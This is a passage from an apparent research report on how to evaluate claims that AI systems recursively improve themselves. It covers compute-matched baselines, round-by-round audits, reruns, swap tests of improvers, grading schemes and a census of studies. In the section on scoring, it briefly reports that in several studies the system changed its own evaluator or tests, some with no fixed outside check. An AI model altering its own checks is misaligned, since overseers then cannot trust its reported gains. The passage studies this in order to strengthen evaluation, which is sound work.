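A final system may do better only because it uses more tokens on each task. Suppose the improved invoice agent reads every invoice nine times and reports the most common answer. If each reading is right 60% of the time, the errors are independent, and there is only one possible wrong answer, a majority vote is right 73% of the time. Voting alone would then produce the whole gain from 60% to 73% in the earlier example, without better instructions. In practice, a model tends to repeat its errors on the same invoice, so voting would usually help less. Letting the original agent vote too, with the same number of tokens, would show how much of the gain remains.

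This concern applies to RRSI. Its final harness used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.56 million for the original, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation produced part of the gain. Extra computation can't explain RRSI's lead over the four rival methods on unfamiliar work, since their harnesses all used more tokens than RRSI's. A fair test against the original harness would let it use the 0.86 million-token difference for additional attempts or checking.

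Even when two final systems take the same resources to run, a comparison should account for the resources used in the search that produced each one. The Mendel Gödel Machine and its baseline each had 200 task evaluations and 24 rounds of self-editing, so a longer search does not explain why Mendel did better. The Red Queen's proof-writer, by contrast, came from a search that had used 88.0 million tokens, while the baseline's had used 21.5 million. At 37.9 million tokens, the Red Queen's best all-round agent scored 3.73, the same as the baseline. The Red Queen's advantage in proof-writing appeared only with a longer search, although Iacob and colleagues report that the baseline had stopped improving by then.

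Comparing the final system with the untouched initial one can also give the self-improvement process credit for work that people did. The Athanor agents received starter code for training models. Running this code once with its default settings, without any research, raised the held-out score from 8.7 to 20.4. The agents reached 46.7 under the same scoring, so the starter code accounts for nearly a third of their total gain. The rest of the gain is large, but the agents used about $10,800 worth of computing to get it. A matched comparison would give the starter code the same computing budget and an automatic search over its settings. If that also reached 46.7, the agents' research would have added nothing beyond the automatic search.

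Simple methods can be hard to beat when the comparison counts every token used. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) tested six methods with two language models on streams of tasks, scoring each task before the agent could learn from it. One method, which only kept a note of limited length, matched or exceeded the accuracy of three elaborate methods, including RRSI, and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens in total. Verifying changes took 75% to 94% of the tokens the elaborate methods used for improvement.

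Careful checking protects an improvement process from false gains, but it is also the main expense. Whether that expense is worthwhile depends on how long the result stays in use. A company that improves a harness once and runs it on millions of tasks can spread the cost across them, but someone with a few hundred invoices to process may do better with a page of notes.

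## Measuring repeated cycles and the improver itself

An audit of the first and last versions of a system tests only the product claim. Testing the process claims requires measurements taken during the run, in further runs, and with improvers working on systems they did not originally work on.

### Audits during a run

To show that gains accumulate, evaluators audit the system at several rounds. They fix the rounds in advance, use the same held-out tasks each time, and keep the results out of the improvement process. If they chose the rounds afterwards, they could pick a few whose scores happen to rise. Stopping the run when an audit score looks good would turn that audit into a development signal.

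In the census by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 27 of the 45 studies that claim accumulating gains audited more than one round. Only seven reported development and audit scores for the same rounds, so readers of the others can't check whether the two diverge.

The schedule should include the untouched system. In *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent running Kimi K2.6 tried to improve a model of the same family by designing its training data. The model solved 33% of 100 programming tasks before the agent started. The first three versions to be scored solved 8%, 10% and 21%, so the scores rose with each version but stayed below the original. The agent's best candidate, in which it had deliberately changed almost nothing, solved 22%.

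The gain from one audit to the next is smaller than the total gain, so detecting it takes a larger test. Suppose a new version of the invoice agent gets 13 invoices right that the previously audited version got wrong, and 7 wrong that it got right. On 200 invoices, that is a gain of 3 points with a margin of error of about 4.4, so it may be due to chance. If the same pattern held on 800 invoices, the margin would halve to about 2.2 points, which is less than the gain.

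*ECG-RSI* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited every round of a process that trains a model to read electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. In each round, an agent studies the model's errors on 3,000 feedback questions and proposes three recipes for new training data. The process trains one version of the model on each recipe and keeps the one that scores best on a separate selection set. The audit score is an average over seven outside benchmarks.

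| Round | Audit score | Gain | Errors on 3,000 feedback questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.15 | | 1,189 |
| 1 | 43.22 | 13.07 | 983 |
| 2 | 46.23 | 3.01 | 803 |
| 3 | 46.61 | 0.38 | 640 |

Feedback errors fell by 206, 180 and 163 in the three rounds, so by that measure the process kept working at nearly the same rate. But the audited gains had almost vanished by the third round, when scores fell on four of the seven benchmarks, one by only 0.15 points. Scores after the first round varied with a standard deviation of 1.40 points, so the third-round gain of 0.38 is indistinguishable from none. Even the second-round gain of 3.01 is only about one and a half times the typical chance difference between two such scores. The run shows a large gain in the first round, a probable one in the second, and nothing measurable in the third.

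An early audit can also rank methods wrongly. Wang and colleagues tried two other search strategies, one of which led by about a point after the first round but finished 2.9 points behind after the third.

*The Trinity* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four iterations of a process that rewrites the harness around Claude Opus 5 without changing the model's weights. The average score rose from 39.1 to 73.2 on 28 training benchmarks, and from 42.1 to 64.1 on 16 benchmarks not used in the rewriting. Most of both gains came in the first iteration. The next three together added 9.4 points on the training benchmarks and 6.4 on the others.

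Part of the first jump came from practice on the benchmarks. Before scoring an evolved harness, the researchers gave it five practice trials on each benchmark and let it keep a summary of what it had learned. The original harness scored 39.1 without this practice and 58.9 with it. Measured from 58.9, the first iteration added 4.9 points on the training benchmarks and the other three added about 3 points each. The total gain is then much smaller but more even across iterations, which is better evidence that improvements accumulate than the headline figures are.

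The final scores also match the scores Tang and colleagues report for picking the best harness for each task in hindsight. An agent that had to choose a harness in advance scored 2 to 3 points lower.

### Scores after the peak

Some processes produce worse results if they run too long. *DataFoundry* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises a program for writing training data. In each round, the system writes a small trial batch, checks it for faults, and changes the part of the program that caused them. The researchers then use the program to produce a full data set and train a small model on it. In mathematics, the trained model's average score was 25.6 with the original program, 28.4 after one round of revision, 28.8 after two, and 26.1 after three. In finance, the score fell from 66.1 after two rounds to 58.3 after three.

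The finance benchmarks contain 746 questions in total. With that many, chance in the choice of questions would typically change the difference between two averages by about 3 points, which makes a fall of nearly 8 points hard to explain by chance. The fall in mathematics could be chance, because one of the seven tests in that average has only 30 questions and another has only 40.

Yang and colleagues stopped after two rounds because their assessments of the trial batches usually got worse after that. This stopping rule is reasonable because it relies on the development signal, but it also limits the claim to two rounds. Anyone who says such a system "keeps improving" should say how many rounds they tested.

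Meng and colleagues tested four agents on six benchmarks, with one search for each of the 24 combinations. In each search, the agent designed training data for a fixed model, saw how the trained model scored, and tried again. In 23 searches, the agent continued after reaching its best score. Eighteen of these ended with a lower score, and the other five matched the earlier best.

The figure is weaker evidence of decline than it appears, because no later score can beat a search's best score. Even if every attempt were equally good and scores varied only by chance, nearly all the searches that continued past their best would end below it. To show that the later attempts were really worse, someone would have to retest the best and last versions on new tasks.

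The same reasoning applies to the more encouraging result that a later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 searches (58%). The searches had a median of 4.5 valid attempts. With four or five equally good attempts, a later one would have the highest score 75% to 80% of the time by chance. The count alone is therefore no evidence that the agents learned from feedback, although some individual gains are too large to be luck. On a mathematics competition, for example, one agent's models stayed below 15% for eight attempts and then reached 55%.

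Each attempt in these searches trained the same original model again, so unlike in the other examples, only the agent's knowledge of what had worked could accumulate.

### Reruns of the whole process

Gains that accumulate in one run may still be luck. To test repeatability, evaluators rerun the whole process from the same initial system and audit each result. Testing one finished system many times takes fewer resources, but it only measures how much that system's performance varies.

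Suppose the final accuracy of the invoice agent varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ_run, because each run meets different invoices and writes different rules. Each audit adds its own chance error, σ_test. For R runs with m separate audits of each, the standard error of the average is

√(σ_run²/R + σ_test²/(R × m))

Auditing the same system more times reduces only the second term. If σ_run is 6 points and σ_test is 3, auditing one final system ten times gives a standard error of 6.1 points, while auditing ten final systems once each gives 2.1.

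*MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) describes a system that detects medical scans doctored with an image editor. The model's weights never change, but over 20 rounds the model reviews its mistakes on labeled images, writes notes for itself, and builds small image-analysis tools. The researchers tried 49 configurations, and the best scored 87.0% on the main test, compared with 79.5% for the same model without any learning.

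They then ran that configuration twice more with new streams of images, and it scored 76.5% and 74.5%. The three runs averaged 79.3%, which is no better than without learning. Picking the best of 49 configurations had favored a lucky run. Another configuration, in which the model combines three separate reviews of its mistakes, scored 86.5% and 81.5%.

Chen and Feng call the second configuration's average gain of 4.5 points genuine, but two runs are weak evidence for that. The three runs of the first configuration had a standard deviation of 6.7 points. If the second varies as much, the standard error of its average gain is 4.7 points. The final system from one run of the second configuration also scored 87.9% on 2,000 new scans, up from 76.5% before learning. With a margin of error of about 1.6 points, this is strong evidence about that system but little evidence of what another run would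 produce.

Reruns can also change the estimated value of a component. In one batch of runs, a bug in the scoring code made the acceptance test accept every proposed change. One configuration finished at 69.5% with the bug and 87.0% without it, so Chen and Feng estimated that the acceptance test added 17.5 points. But reruns did not reproduce the 87.0% score. With the three-run average in its place, the difference is about 10 points, and that estimate still relies on a single run with the bug.

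The number of reruns needed depends on the claim, which may be about how often the process produces a gain or how large the gain is on average. The table assumes that every run shows a gain and that the results follow a normal distribution, varying as much as the three runs above.

| Runs, all with a gain | Chance of this if gains and losses were equally likely | Lowest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence | 95% margin of error for the average gain |
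|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 22% | ±60 points |
| 3 | 12.5% | 37% | ±17 points |
| 10 | 0.1% | 74% | ±5 points |

The margin for two runs is so wide because two results give almost no information about how much a third might differ. Two successes do show that the process can work more than once. Three runs with large gains are encouraging, but a process that fails more often than it succeeds could still produce them. Ten runs can support a statement about reliability if the researchers report every run they started, including those that crashed or got worse.

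### Why an ordinary run can't isolate the improver

Even ten successful runs don't show whether the improver itself got better, because the system and its improver change together. A later improver always works on a different system than the earlier one did.

Recall the two states, A and B, that Chen, Zhu and Zheng imagine. An ordinary run fills only two of the four cells in this table:

| | Starting from A | Starting from B |
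|---|---|---|
| Early improver | 0.1 | not observed |
| Late improver | not observed | 0.8 |

Let g(s, I) be the expected audited gain when improver I works on system s with a given budget. The observed difference of 0.7 has two parts:

g(B, late) − g(A, early) = [g(B, late) − g(A, late)] + [g(A, late) − g(A, early)]

The first bracket is the effect of starting from an easier system, and the second is the effect of the better improver. Both contain g(A, late), which nobody has measured, so the run's data can't separate the two effects. If the late improver would also have gained 0.1 from A, the first bracket is 0.7 and the improver's effect is zero. If it would have gained 0.8, the first bracket is zero and the whole difference is due to the better improver.

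Repeating the run measures the two filled cells more precisely, but it leaves the other two empty unless a repeat happens to pair a different improver with the same system. Comparing moments when the system had equal scores doesn't solve the problem either, since A and B both score zero.

The error can also hide a real improvement. Suppose the invoice agent's drafting prompt gets much better while the agent's accuracy rises from 60% to 95%. The late prompt can add at most 5 points, so it may look worse than the early one, which could add as many as 40.

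### The swap test

The remedy is to give both improvers the same system to work on. For the invoice agent, the test could go as follows:

1. Before the run, decide which improvers to compare, such as the drafting prompts from the first and twentieth days. Save each one separately from the instruction file.
2. Choose the starting systems in advance, for example the original instruction file and the file from the tenth day.
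3. Make identical copies of each starting system and give one to each improver. Remove any notes, memory or partial solutions that an improver might bring along.
4. Give both improvers the same budget, and specify what it covers, such as the number of drafts, tokens or dollars.
5. Let each improver produce a new instruction file, using the same rule for choosing among drafts.
6. Audit all the new files on held-out invoices that neither improver has seen.
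7. Repeat the test, and report the average difference with a margin of error.

Suppose that, starting from the original file, the first prompt adds 4 points on average and the twentieth adds 7. Starting from the tenth-day file, both add 1. The twentieth prompt is then 3 points better than the first on the original file, but no better on the tenth-day file. An average advantage of 1.5 points would hide this difference, so the report should give the result for each starting system separately.

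The third step is easy to get wrong. In one of the studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, the later improver brought pieces of earlier solutions to the new tasks, so the two improvers did not start equal. The test also requires an improver that can be separated from the rest of the system. When the model being improved is also the improver, evaluators can have the old and new models each revise the same third system.

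Of the 26 studies in the census that claim a better improver, only four compared earlier and later improvers from identical starting points with matched budgets. Three more used identical starting points but did not state that the budgets matched. Twenty-three of the 26 report some related comparison, and the proposed method did better in 22 of those.

One of the four is STOP (Self-Taught Optimizer), which Zelikman and colleagues described in 2024. STOP starts with a program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then has this program improve itself. The researchers gave the original and self-improved versions the same held-out tasks with the same initial solutions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that the self-improved version did better with GPT-4 as the language model, but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

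The improver's code was therefore better only when a capable enough model ran it. All three models are now old, so the result can't show which current models are capable enough. Still, a claim that an improver is better should name the model that runs it. A swap test on a small, cheap model may also miss an improvement that would appear with a stronger one.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer positive case. The system can change its training data, harness or weights. A scheduling agent decides the order of these changes and revises the rules for proposing them. After a full series of changes, another agent revises the scheduling rules. The target model fills all these roles, so the gains cannot come from a stronger outside model.

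In the swap test, the researchers ran the original improver on one copy of a released system and the revised improver on another, with the same budget and sealed test data. The original added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2. This is direct evidence that the revised improver is better, because both started with the same system. The 2.3-point difference applies only to that system and to the coding and science questions in the test. A broader claim would need tests on more starting systems, and reruns to show how much the two gains vary.

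A swap test may also end without a clear winner, as it did for the research agent AIDE². Such a result still limits how large the improver's advantage could be under the tested conditions.

### Evolving and frozen improvers

Seven of the 26 studies that claim a better improver rely on a different comparison. They start two full runs from the same system, let the improver change in one, and freeze it in the other.

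The design shows whether letting the improver change is worthwhile over a whole run. This may be the more useful result for someone deciding how to build a system, because it includes the time wasted on bad changes to the improver as well as the benefits of good ones. But it does not show that the later improver is better than the earlier one at the same job, because after the first round the two runs contain different systems, and one may have become easier to improve.

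The two tests can give different results. Suppose the invoice agent finds an excellent drafting prompt on the nineteenth day of a twenty-day run. A swap test would show a large advantage for the new prompt. But the evolving run might still do only as well as the frozen one overall, because the new prompt had only a day to help.

*Hyperagents* (2026) presents a system whose improver can itself be changed. It extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent's ability to modify itself depends on its ability to write code. A link between task skill and self-modification is less plausible for other kinds of work, since an agent that gets better at grading essays may not get better at editing its own program. A hyperagent therefore combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which writes the next version, in one editable program. The meta agent can rewrite itself as well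 as the task agent.

The researchers compared full runs in which the meta agent could change with runs in which it stayed fixed. They also moved evolved agents to new tasks, which comes closer to a swap test. But the task agent moved with the meta agent, so the evolved side started with a different task-solver. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore do not count this as a comparison from identical starting points. Putting both agents in one program gives the system more freedom to change but makes the improver harder to test separately.

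The electrocardiogram study also includes a comparison of this kind. Its improver includes procedures that alter heart tracings to make new training questions, and the process repairs these procedures when their output fails a check. After the first round, the model scored 43.22 with repairs allowed and 39.29 with the procedures frozen. The frozen version also needed 36,723 candidate questions to get 10,000 acceptable ones, while the version with repairs needed 16,193. Repairing the procedures clearly helped in that round, but the comparison doesn't show whether the repaired procedures would help as much on the third-round model, where gains had nearly stopped.

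### Compounding gains

The strongest process claim is that the improver gets better by a larger amount each cycle. Forecasts of runaway progress depend on something like this, and people often mistake rising scores for evidence of it.

Suppose a system gains 10 points in its first round, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third. If each gain continues to be half the previous one, the total gain can never exceed 10/(1 − 0.5), or 20 points. Another system gains 2, 3 and 4.5 points, each gain 1.5 times the one before. After three rounds it has gained 9.5 points and the first system has gained 17.5. If both patterns continue, the second system's total gain passes the first's in the fifth round.

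Growing gains in a single run are still not proof of compounding, because a fixed improver may be moving on to systems that are easier to improve. Testing the claim requires a series of swap tests in which successive improvers all start from the same system. These invented results show the difference:

| Improver | Gain from the common start: better improvers without compounding | Gain from the common start: compounding |
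|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 4 |
| After round 1 | 7 | 5 |
| After round 2 | 8.5 | 7 |
| After round 3 | 9.25 | 10 |

In the middle column, each new improver beats the last, but its advantage shrinks from 3 points to 1.5 and then 0.75. In the right-hand column, the advantage grows from 1 point to 2 and then 3. Only the growing advantage supports a claim of compounding over these three rounds.

Researchers have to choose the scale for measuring gains before they see the results, because someone who chooses it afterwards can often find one on which gains appear to grow. For example, suppose a system starts with a score of 60% and an improver halves its error rate each round. The score rises by 20 points, then 10, then 5, because there is less room for improvement as it approaches 100%. The proportional reduction in error, however, is the same each round.

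The total cost of producing each improver, including failed candidates, evaluation, data and human work, matters just as much. If the third improver has twice the advantage of the second but cost ten times as much, the gain per dollar has fallen. A process that depends on a rapidly growing budget may show compounding scores for a while, but the gains will stop when the money runs out.

Measuring growth also takes many trials. Suppose the result of a single trial varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. To compare two improvers with a margin of error of 2 points, researchers need about 18 independent trials of each, or 36 in all. To measure with the same margin whether the advantage grew from one step to the next, they need three improvers and about 52 trials of each, or 156 in all. Growth requires more trials because it is a difference between two differences, each with its own error.

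### The cost of testing the process

Researchers can reasonably object that such tests cost too much. A team that spends months training a large model can't do so ten times. Chen, Zhu and Zheng acknowledge that full reruns are expensive when each one trains models or runs many agents. In their census, 66 of the 90 studies report either a single run or no number of runs.

The objection is much stronger for some systems than for others. In the study by Meng and colleagues, training and running the model being improved took 6.6 hours and cost about $63 in the median search, so ten searches would cost about $630 plus the cost of running the agent. All 49 configurations of the medical-scan detector together cost less than the main training run of the original model. But ten runs like Athanor's would cost over $100,000 in computing.

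An audit can use more tokens than the process it measures. The harness-rewriting process of Tang and colleagues used 406 million tokens in its first iteration, and running the resulting harnesses on all the benchmarks used about 1,060 million. A team in this position could audit a fixed sample of tasks in most rounds and run the full set only at the beginning, middle and end.

Cost explains the lack of reruns better than it explains the lack of swap tests. Most studies that report a better improver already include a comparison, but it can't isolate the improver's effect. In some of them, the money for another ordinary run could pay for a swap test instead.

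Evaluators can reduce the amount of testing further with a short swap test, which gives each improver a single round instead of a full run. This will miss changes that help only in later rounds, but it can detect an improver that writes better revisions from the first round. Evaluators can also pair the trials, giving both improvers the same examples in the same order. If the paired results then correlate at 0.75, a quarter as many trials will give the same precision.

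Using a smaller model also saves money, but the STOP results show that an improver's advantage may depend on the model. Researchers can use small-scale tests to find promising improvers, then repeat the most important comparison at full scale.

Saving the improver and the rest of the system at scheduled rounds costs very little. If the researchers publish these copies along with the starting system, others can run the swap test later with their own money and held-out tasks. If even that is impossible, Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend limiting the claim to the single run observed.

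## Schemes for grading the evidence

An observer who has read the code, audited the final system and perhaps run a swap test may have a dozen findings. A grading scheme reduces them to a few labels that other people can compare across systems. People design these schemes to answer different questions, so the same system can score well on one and get no credit on another.

### Two scales made for self-improvement

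Chen, Zhu and Zheng sort studies into five tiers by the tests they report. The counts below are for the 90 self-described RSI studies in their census.

| Tier | What the study reports | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A demonstration, with no measurement of the change | 2 |
| E1 | A measured gain, but only on the development tasks | 7 |
| E2 | A test of the final system on tasks at least partly separate from development | 36 |
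| E3 | E2, plus audits over several rounds or of repeated runs | 32 |
| E4 | E3, plus an improver-related comparison at a matched budget | 13 |

A study's tier depends on its design, not its results. A team that audits every round can reach E3 even if it finds that its agent got worse.

Han and colleagues designed a four-level scale for robots and other physical systems that also fits the invoice agent. At L0, feedback helps the agent with the current invoice, and the change disappears at the next reset. At L1, the agent keeps something that improves its later work. At L2, it revises its own improver and uses the revision in later rounds, whether or not the revision helps. L3 requires a swap test in which the revised improver produces larger gains than the original.

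For L3, the revised improver's own gain should also be positive. If the old drafting prompt lowers the agent's score by 5 points and the new one lowers it by 2, the new prompt is 3 points better but still harmful.

Han and colleagues record human help and the physical setting separately from the level. If the level included them, an autonomous robot in a simulation might outrank a real one that people sometimes have to reset, even if the evidence of improvement were equally good. They also warn against classing failed systems as L0, because L0 is a positive finding. Wang's household robot therefore doesn't count as L0 just because it failed.

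### Older schemes that separate parts from wholes

Engineers had to distinguish working components from working systems long before AI agents existed. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* rank a technology from 1 to 9. For software, level 3 covers tests of separate components, level 4 covers components working together, and level 5 covers the end-to-end system in a relevant environment. At level 9, the software has worked in a real mission. *TRL definitions AIST*, an older NASA version, puts the end-to-end demonstration at level 6, so a quoted level can be ambiguous without its version.

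These levels measure readiness for use, not improvement. The invoice agent could run for years without a fault, reach level 9, and still read invoices no better than it did on its first day.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, recommends badges for the code and data behind a research paper. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* describes three separate badges, and a paper can hold any combination of them. sysartifacts' *Badges* gives the conditions for each. "Available" means the authors have put their materials in a public archive. "Functional" means the materials are documented, complete and runnable, with evidence of verification and validation. "Results Reproduced" means another team has obtained the main results, partly by using the authors' materials.

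*New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains that ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated", so the meaning of a badge depends on which version of the terminology it uses. For a self-improving system, readers also need to know whether the team repeating the work reran the whole improvement process or only retested the final version.

In medicine, the GRADE system rates how certain the evidence is for each outcome of a treatment. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) lists four ratings: high, moderate, low and very low. Reviewers consider five possible weaknesses: risk of bias, inconsistency, imprecision, publication bias and indirectness.

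Of the reasons to lower a rating, indirectness applies most clearly to component tests. MAGICapp's *How to rate indirectness* defines direct evidence as research that compares the treatments of interest in the patients of interest and measures outcomes that matter to those patients. When a study differs on one of these points, reviewers have to judge whether the difference would change the result. *Core GRADE 5* advises them to be more willing to lower the rating when a substantial change is more likely.

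A test of how well an invoice agent reads due dates is indirect evidence about how many whole invoices it gets right. The test is a good guide if nearly all the agent's mistakes involve due dates, but a poor one if half of them involve amounts. GRADEpro's *GRADE Handbook* calls this kind of substitute measure a surrogate outcome.

Suppose the invoice agent has working code and 40 passing unit tests, but nobody has measured whether it improves:

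| Scheme | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| E0 to E4 | E0 if the process has run, otherwise no tier | Unit tests don't measure an improvement |
| L0 to L3 | No level | Even L0 requires feedback to change a real attempt |
| NASA's levels | Level 3, or 4 with integration tests | The tests cover separate components |
| ACM's badges | Up to two of the three | The code may be available and functional, but there are no results to reproduce |
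| GRADE | No rating, or very low if reviewers accept the tests as indirect evidence | Nobody has measured the outcome |

The maker could truthfully say that the agent qualified for two of ACM's three badges. The earlier version that passed 40 tests but lost every accepted improvement overnight might have qualified for the same two.

### What 114 studies report

On October 17, 2026, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched arXiv, a public archive of research papers, for titles and abstracts containing "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. They found 173 papers, 106 of them posted since the start of September. They excluded 49 from the title and abstract alone, mostly surveys, theory, position papers and benchmarks, and ten more after reading the full text. The remaining 114 studies all ran an improvement process and described the outcome, good or bad. Of these, 90 call their own systems recursively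 self-improving, and 24 use the phrase only as motivation.

An AI assistant read each paper, proposed codes for 30 items and pointed to the supporting passages. People then coded a random sample of the studies, 29 of which stayed in the census. The table compares the main rates with those in the sample and in the other 85 studies. The last two columns include both kinds of study.

| What the study reports | The 90 self-described studies | Sample coded by people (29) | Other studies (85) |
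|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 41% | 64% |
| Audits over several rounds | 43% | 45% | 39% |
| Two or more audited reruns | 22% | 14% | 25% |
| A comparison method with a matched budget | 37% | 34% | 32% |
| A null control | 19% | 28% | 15% |
| A promotion rule that allows for noise | 19% | 14% | 20% |
| A framing wider than the tests | 30% | 55% | 19% |

Counting partly separate tests too adds 27 studies and raises the 60% to 90%. Fourteen of these studies also used the test tasks for selection, such as choosing which version to report. Five used held-out tasks for only part of the main result, and eight didn't report how the test tasks related to development.

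Claims about the improver have the weakest support, because only four of the 26 studies that make them report matched swap tests. Only six of the 90 studies combine audits over several rounds, audited reruns and a comparison method with a matched budget.

The 95% intervals are 50% to 70% for tests on separate tasks, 15% to 32% for audited reruns, and 6% to 34% for swap tests among the studies that claim a better improver. These intervals account only for chance, not for mistakes in the coding.

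### How reliable the census is

To check the coding, a person coded 30 random studies without seeing the AI assistant's answers. The two sets of codes differed in 177 of 900 places. A third reader, who didn't know which answers came from whom, settled each difference using the full text, siding with the human coder 174 times and the AI-assisted pass three times. Counting agreements as correct, the AI-assisted codes were right 81% of the time.

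The standard also has limits. One reader settled all the disagreements, and nobody reviewed the codes that the person and the AI agreed on, so any mistakes they shared would remain.

Some items were also much harder to code than others. Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On audited reruns, the coders agreed for 97% of studies, with a kappa of 0.87. They agreed for only 67% on whether a study had used its test tasks for selection. They would have agreed for about 48% by chance, so kappa was only 0.36.

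Chen, Zhu and Zheng then clarified their rules and had the affected items recoded for every study, again with AI assistance. Nobody checked most of the new codes individually, and the codes probably still overstate how many studies ran separate tests. In the sample, the first AI-assisted pass found such tests in 66% of studies, and the final figure was 41%. Outside the sample, the figure is still 64%.

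The 60% in the headline is therefore probably too high. A better estimate is 45%, the share of the 22 self-described RSI studies in the sample that had separate tests, meaning tests on tasks unused for selection. With so few studies, the 95% interval is wide, from about 27% to 65%. Only 14% had audited reruns (95% interval about 5% to 33%). The finding that audited reruns are rarer than separate tests is still supported. In the full sample, ten studies had separate tests but no audited reruns, and two had the reverse.

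The count of swap tests is more reliable because a second coder independently coded every study that claimed a better improver or appeared to test one. The two coders agreed on the type of comparison 81% of the time (kappa = 0.74).

A search for one phrase misses similar systems that go by other names. As a partial check, Chen, Zhu and Zheng coded 20 well-known works that Wu, Xu and colleagues had chosen as representative in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (2026). Nine had tests on tasks that had not been used for selection, and five had audited reruns. Eight claimed to have produced a better improver, and only one, STOP, had run a swap test with a matched budget.

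### One ladder or a grade for each claim

A single ladder of evidence works only if each tier includes everything below it, and the five claims about self-improvement don't form such a sequence. A ladder is still convenient, because a journal could require E3, for example, and a researcher can count how many studies reach each tier.

Tiers E4 and E2 would both mislead someone looking for evidence of a better improver. Only four of the 13 studies in the top tier, E4, included a swap test with a matched budget. The other nine reached E4 through other comparisons, such as freezing the evaluator or running a rival method. CollabFlow's developers did run a matched swap test, but their system is at E2 because its study reports neither audits over several rounds nor audited reruns.

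The E4 label is also hard to apply consistently. Before disagreements were resolved, the AI-assisted pass and the human coder agreed 83% of the time on whether a study belonged in E4. Because few studies belong there, chance alone would have produced about 79% agreement, so kappa was 0.19.

A tier can also combine evidence from experiments that have little to do with one another. Suppose the invoice agent's maker reports three:

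1. The final instructions do better than the original ones on 200 separate invoices, but the maker had used those invoices to choose the best saved version. This partly separate test is enough for E2.
2. The maker runs the whole process twice on receipts and audits both results. Accuracy rises by 6 points in one run and falls by 5 in the other. Audited reruns raise the tier to E3.
3. The agent writes letters to suppliers in two runs with equal budgets. Its drafting prompt can change in one run and stays frozen in the other. The changing prompt does better according to the same AI judge that guided the changes. This comparison raises the tier to E4.

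The study reaches the top tier without properly supporting any claim. Selection may explain the gain on invoices, and the gain on receipts did not repeat. The letters experiment compares full runs instead of giving two improvers the same starting system, and its judge is not independent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng acknowledge that a study can reach E4 even if no single experiment meets the requirements for a claim about the improver, and they use the tiers only as a summary.

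One proposed reporting standard is organized by claim. Every study should state its claim and scope, describe the development signal and the audit, explain how it chose the version it reports, and give the numbers of candidates and runs, and the costs. It should also record human repairs and any changes to the evaluator. Other requirements depend on the claim, so a team that claims only a better product doesn't have to run a swap test.

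Some requirements apply only in certain situations. For example, a null control is required when the process scored many candidates. If an AI model grades the audit, researchers should check its verdicts against a reference on outputs produced after optimization.

Separate grades take longer to read, but they let readers focus on the evidence that matters to their decision. A buyer can ask for strong evidence of a better product and ignore the other grades, while a regulator worried about accelerating progress can look at the grades for the improver and for compounding. A ladder is still useful for sorting a large literature, as long as nobody treats the tier as a verdict on a particular claim.

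### Who grades, and how independently

A grade also depends on who assigns it and what evidence they have. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, score the independence of an audit from 0 to 3 on three questions:

- Who controls and pays the auditor?
- Which models, tools and other components does the auditor share with the system?
- Who could have altered the evidence without being noticed?

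The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. Suppose a second team at the invoice agent's maker audits the agent with the same AI model and tools, using ordinary logs from the model's provider. The audit scores 1, 0 and 1, so the grade is 0. An outside firm that the maker pays scores 2 on the first question. It can score 3 on the second if it checks the results with a fixed script and its own copy of the data. If it also uses signed logs with an outside witness, it scores 2 on the third, and the overall grade is 2.

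The second question matters because similar models tend to make similar mistakes. If the errors of n graders have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent graders. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than two.

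If the maker won't disclose which components the auditor shares, the second score can't exceed 1. AI systems may collect evidence, but a named person must sign the conclusion and have the authority to withhold it.

Using the lowest score assumes that a 2 on one scale is comparable to a 2 on another, which nobody has established. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that an internal audit like the one above would find and report only 5.9% of certain faults that the agent had missed. They chose the inputs instead of measuring them, so the figure illustrates their model but is weak evidence about real audits. Independence also can't make up for incomplete evidence. A signed log may be authentic and still cover only half the invoices, so each record should state what it covers and leaves out.

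How an experiment is scored raises the same concerns. In the census, 57 of the 90 studies checked their results only by running programs or comparing answers with a reference. Only one of the 25 studies with open-ended tasks relied on human raters alone. In 14 studies, the system changed its own evaluator or tests, and eight of those studies reported no fixed outside standard for the changes.

### A one-page grading form

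Two people should fill in this form separately, because a single grader can easily misread a study. An AI assistant may find the relevant passages, but a person should check every entry.

*Part 1: the claim and its source*

- The claim in the speaker's words, and a testable version of it
- The system, its version and the date of the test
- For the code that should produce the improvement: does it exist, can the program reach it, did it run, and did it affect later behavior?
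- Who ran the tests, who paid for them, what they share with the system, and who could have altered the records
- The smallest gain that would matter, chosen before looking at the results

*Part 2: a grade for each claim*

| Claim | Essential | Also needed | Grade and supporting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | Original and final versions tested on held-out tasks | Matched budgets, independent scoring, margin of error | |
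| Accumulation | Audits of several rounds on the same held-out tasks | Rounds fixed in advance, development scores, margin of error | |
| Repeatability | Two or more audited runs of the whole process from the same start | Results of every run started, variation between runs | |
| Better improver | Earlier and later improvers tested from identical starting systems | Matched budgets, held-out audit, a positive gain from the later improver, margin of error | |
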